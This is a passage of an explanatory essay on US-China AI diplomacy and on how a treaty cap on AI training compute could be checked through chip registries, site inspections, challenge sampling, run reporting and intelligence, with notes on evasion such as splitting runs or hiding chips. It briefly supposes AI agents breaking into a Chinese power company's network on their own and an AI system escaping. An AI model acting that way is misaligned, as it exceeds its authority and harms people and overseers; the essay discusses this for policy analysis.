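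The two governments still reached the November 2024 understanding that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested. The team's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in both governments.

At a Washington summit that September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. Neither account mentions a limit on development, and the governments have not publicly defined an incident. These omissions matter more than the minor differences between the accounts. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council promised one "in November 2026".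 The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI".

A channel of this kind could help Washington convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network on their own. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The White House began working on company reporting in October. But warning each other after an AI system escapes wouldn't stop either country from building such systems.

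Economic officials lead the US-China dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Including AI in the trade talks helps because they take place regularly and have both presidents' attention. But AI safety then shares an agenda with tariffs and chips, and the agencies that would have to check compliance with a limit are not in charge.

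The arrangement survived a serious quarrel. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

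Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI and to start no major operation without a human involved. He said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement, and he argued that American companies had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so it is at most an unwritten limit on how armed forces use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

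The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next session of the dialogue was due on November 27, but it is unclear whether the session took place. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Bessent had expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to create a direct line for serious incidents. Shared tests would help anyone who later wanted a limit, because the governments would at least be measuring the same thing.

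Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He suggests Trump is willing to talk partly because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to win the race, or at least draw level, has little reason to freeze it. The two governments would also disagree about where to set a limit. A ceiling above the best Chinese model but below the best American one would let China catch up while the United States waited. A separate, lower ceiling for China would look like the trap Sullivan described.

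The claim that China would never reciprocate a limit on training is still a guess, because the American government has not offered one. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### What it would take to check a limit on training

Suppose the two governments agreed that no training run could use more than 10²⁷ operations. A modern AI chip might perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second during training, or 8.64 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Reaching the limit would therefore take about 116,000 chips running for 100 days, or 32,000 running for a year. Inspectors would be looking for groups of chips of roughly that size.

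Counting chips is the natural place to start, because few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Every new chip would get a unique number in a registry. Owners would report each sale or move, and auditors would visit randomly chosen owners to check that the chips were where they were listed.

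A registry can reveal that a large shipment has gone missing, but it can't show how the remaining chips are being used. It would also miss smuggled chips, chips sold before it began, and chips from any factory that inspectors couldn't enter. The last gap is growing as China builds its own chip industry. If a country owned 4 million chips and the count missed 3 percent of them, those 120,000 uncounted chips could complete a forbidden training run in about 100 days. If the count missed only 1 percent, the uncounted chips could still complete the run within a year. Even this imperfect count would require each country to reveal how many chips its factories can produce and how many its armed forces buy.

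Inspecting data centers would show whether the chips were really there and whether anyone had tampered with them. Large sites are fairly easy to find. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 116,000 chips need more than 200 megawatts, and satellites can see the substations and cooling equipment. The slower run with 32,000 chips would need about 64 megawatts, which is easier to hide inside an industrial complex or spread over several sites.

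An inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Belfield describes one proposed remedy, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but it may also be doing legitimate work, so the auditor would have to investigate further. If 116,000 of 4 million registered chips were secretly being used for training, a challenge to 100 random chips would reach at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.95. Sampling is therefore a very efficient way to check registered chips, but it can't detect unregistered ones.

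The auditor in this scheme learns whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. An inspector who visits in person could learn much more, including how a company connects its chips, which is a valuable commercial secret, and how a saboteur might get in.

**Reporting large training runs** would give inspectors a record to check their findings against. In Belfield's scheme, a company would tell its government before starting a large run and explain why the run was acceptably safe. Runs might later need regulators' approval, as rocket launches do. For an international limit, governments would exchange the reports or send them to a common body.

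Reports let officials catch honest mistakes and give them a false statement to cite when a company lies, but a secret project won't file a report. A developer could also get around the limit by splitting its work into several training runs, each below the limit, or by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reports also reveal companies' plans and schedules, and a detailed safety argument might reveal methods that a competitor could copy.

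**Intelligence collection** is the only one of these methods that works without the other side's cooperation. Satellites can search for undeclared sites, and intercepted messages, informants and disgruntled engineers might reveal a project that appears in no registry. But spies can easily miss a better algorithm, as the surprise over DeepSeek suggested. To convince other governments that China was cheating, the United States might also have to expose the satellite, intercept or person that provided the evidence.

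The four methods work much better together, since the registry shows inspectors where to go and intelligence agencies can search for chips that inspectors miss. Governments could start a registry, site visits and satellite surveillance with existing technology, but they can't yet confirm what a chip has computed without also learning secrets about the model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the technology for verifying claims about AI systems as fairly new, and cites an estimate that chips with flexible, built-in controls could still take several years to develop.

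Better training methods would make all of this harder. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a secret project could do with about 13,000 chips what had taken 116,000 when the agreement began. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Belfield concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many locations, meant that powerful AI no longer required huge concentrations of chips.

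### An agency for AI and a bargain over chips

Someone would have to run the registry and send the inspectors. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and also checks that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would share the benefits of AI research while monitoring safeguards. It would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, and it would monitor compliance and try out inspections only in its later phases.

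Countries would join partly to get chips. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. The agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get help with civilian nuclear power.

This bargain was more attractive to China in 2024 than it is now. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could legally buy, because China was trying to develop its own. He thought China was many years behind, so better chips than the H200 might still tempt it. But China is spending heavily to escape American control of its chip supply and will hesitate to accept a new form of dependence. The November restrictions on remote access probably made it more reluctant.

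Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. He would begin with the United States and its allies, which is a sensible way to get started. But an official who opposes American restraint because of China would get no reassurance until China joined.

### How a state could show that it is holding back

Patell and Guest consider the problem from the perspective of the state that others suspect. By "restraint" they mean that the United States would decide not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. This differs from limiting AI development, since a government could keep such a promise while building AI as fast as possible. But both kinds of promise are hard to believe for similar reasons.

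A rival state would have two reasons to doubt American commitments. Anything that seems a serious loss to a government today may seem trivial once AI has made that government overwhelmingly powerful. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and current ones may be tempted by their new power. A rival therefore has to judge how a future American government would behave in a position no government has ever been in.

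A government can't prove to a rival that it is peaceful by making sacrifices as a gesture of goodwill. Suppose a war would leave the United States 50 units worse off, and such a gesture would prevent it. A government with no wish to dominate anyone would sacrifice up to 50 units to make the gesture. A government that expected to gain 100 units from dominating its rivals later would sacrifice up to 150, because avoiding war also preserves its chance to dominate. The aggressive government would be willing to make every gesture that the peaceful one would, so the rival can't use the gesture to tell them apart.

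A penalty for breaking a promise is more convincing. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. In the example, a deposit of 120 would make breaking the promise a net loss of 20. But the deposit has to exceed the prize, which could be enormous, and someone has to be able to withhold it from the most powerful country on Earth. Patell and Guest also consider putting respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. But developers can't yet make models follow such documents reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to ignore them.

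A limit on development avoids part of this difficulty because it applies before anyone has overwhelming power. If the United States broke a training cap, China could still resume its own program or retaliate, so it wouldn't have to rely on the goodwill of a state it couldn't beat. China would still have to believe that the United States had no secret project. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out unknown systems might require a country to let others track large amounts of its computing power. A president could switch off a famous data center in front of foreign journalists, but that would prove little if nobody could account for the country's other chips.

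They don't think reassurance has to be perfect. China may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy the Chinese state. Given these doubts, even modest reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. Imperfect checking might be enough for a training limit too. In the earlier example of an official choosing between policies, an agreement was better than racing as long as its chance of failing was below 48 percent. Officials who demand near-certainty set a higher standard than that, though a single successful secret project might do more damage than the example assumed.

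### Inspectors who would also be inspected

Intelligence agencies would do much of the checking of compliance with a limit. They run the satellites, intercept the messages and recruit the informants, and they would probably supply some of the experts for inspections. An agreement could appeal to them because the NSA would learn far more about Chinese data centers from a registry and regular visits than from spying alone, and Congress would have a good reason to increase the agency's budget. When the Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban in 1963, they wanted better means of detecting Soviet violations, and their successors would surely ask for something similar.

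The same agencies have the most to hide. They want frontier models for codebreaking, cyber operations and analyzing intercepts. A foreign inspector who learned the size and location of their computing clusters would learn something about what they can do. The Pentagon would worry that an inspector might find a way to disable systems its forces depend on. China's Ministry of State Security would fear the same from American inspectors, probably more strongly, since Chinese officials already suspect that limits are a trap.

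They would have good reason to suspect the inspectors, too. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Any intelligence agency invited into a rival's most important data centers would be tempted to do the same, and would assume the rival was planning to do so too.

Governments could exempt classified sites, but an exemption large enough to be useful to the agencies might also be large enough to defeat the agreement, because 32,000 chips in a secret military data center could exceed the example limit within a year. A better compromise might let inspectors count the chips and measure the electricity at a classified site without seeing anything else. Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on similar equipment that can confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing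 its design. For AI, both governments would have to trust the measuring device, so each would want to take it apart and would not want to use one the other had built.

Before signing a treaty, a president would ask the intelligence agencies whether they could detect Chinese cheating, and senators would ask again before voting on it. An agency that didn't want foreigners near its own computers could answer that no available method was good enough. That answer might well be right, but few people outside the agency would have the information to check it.
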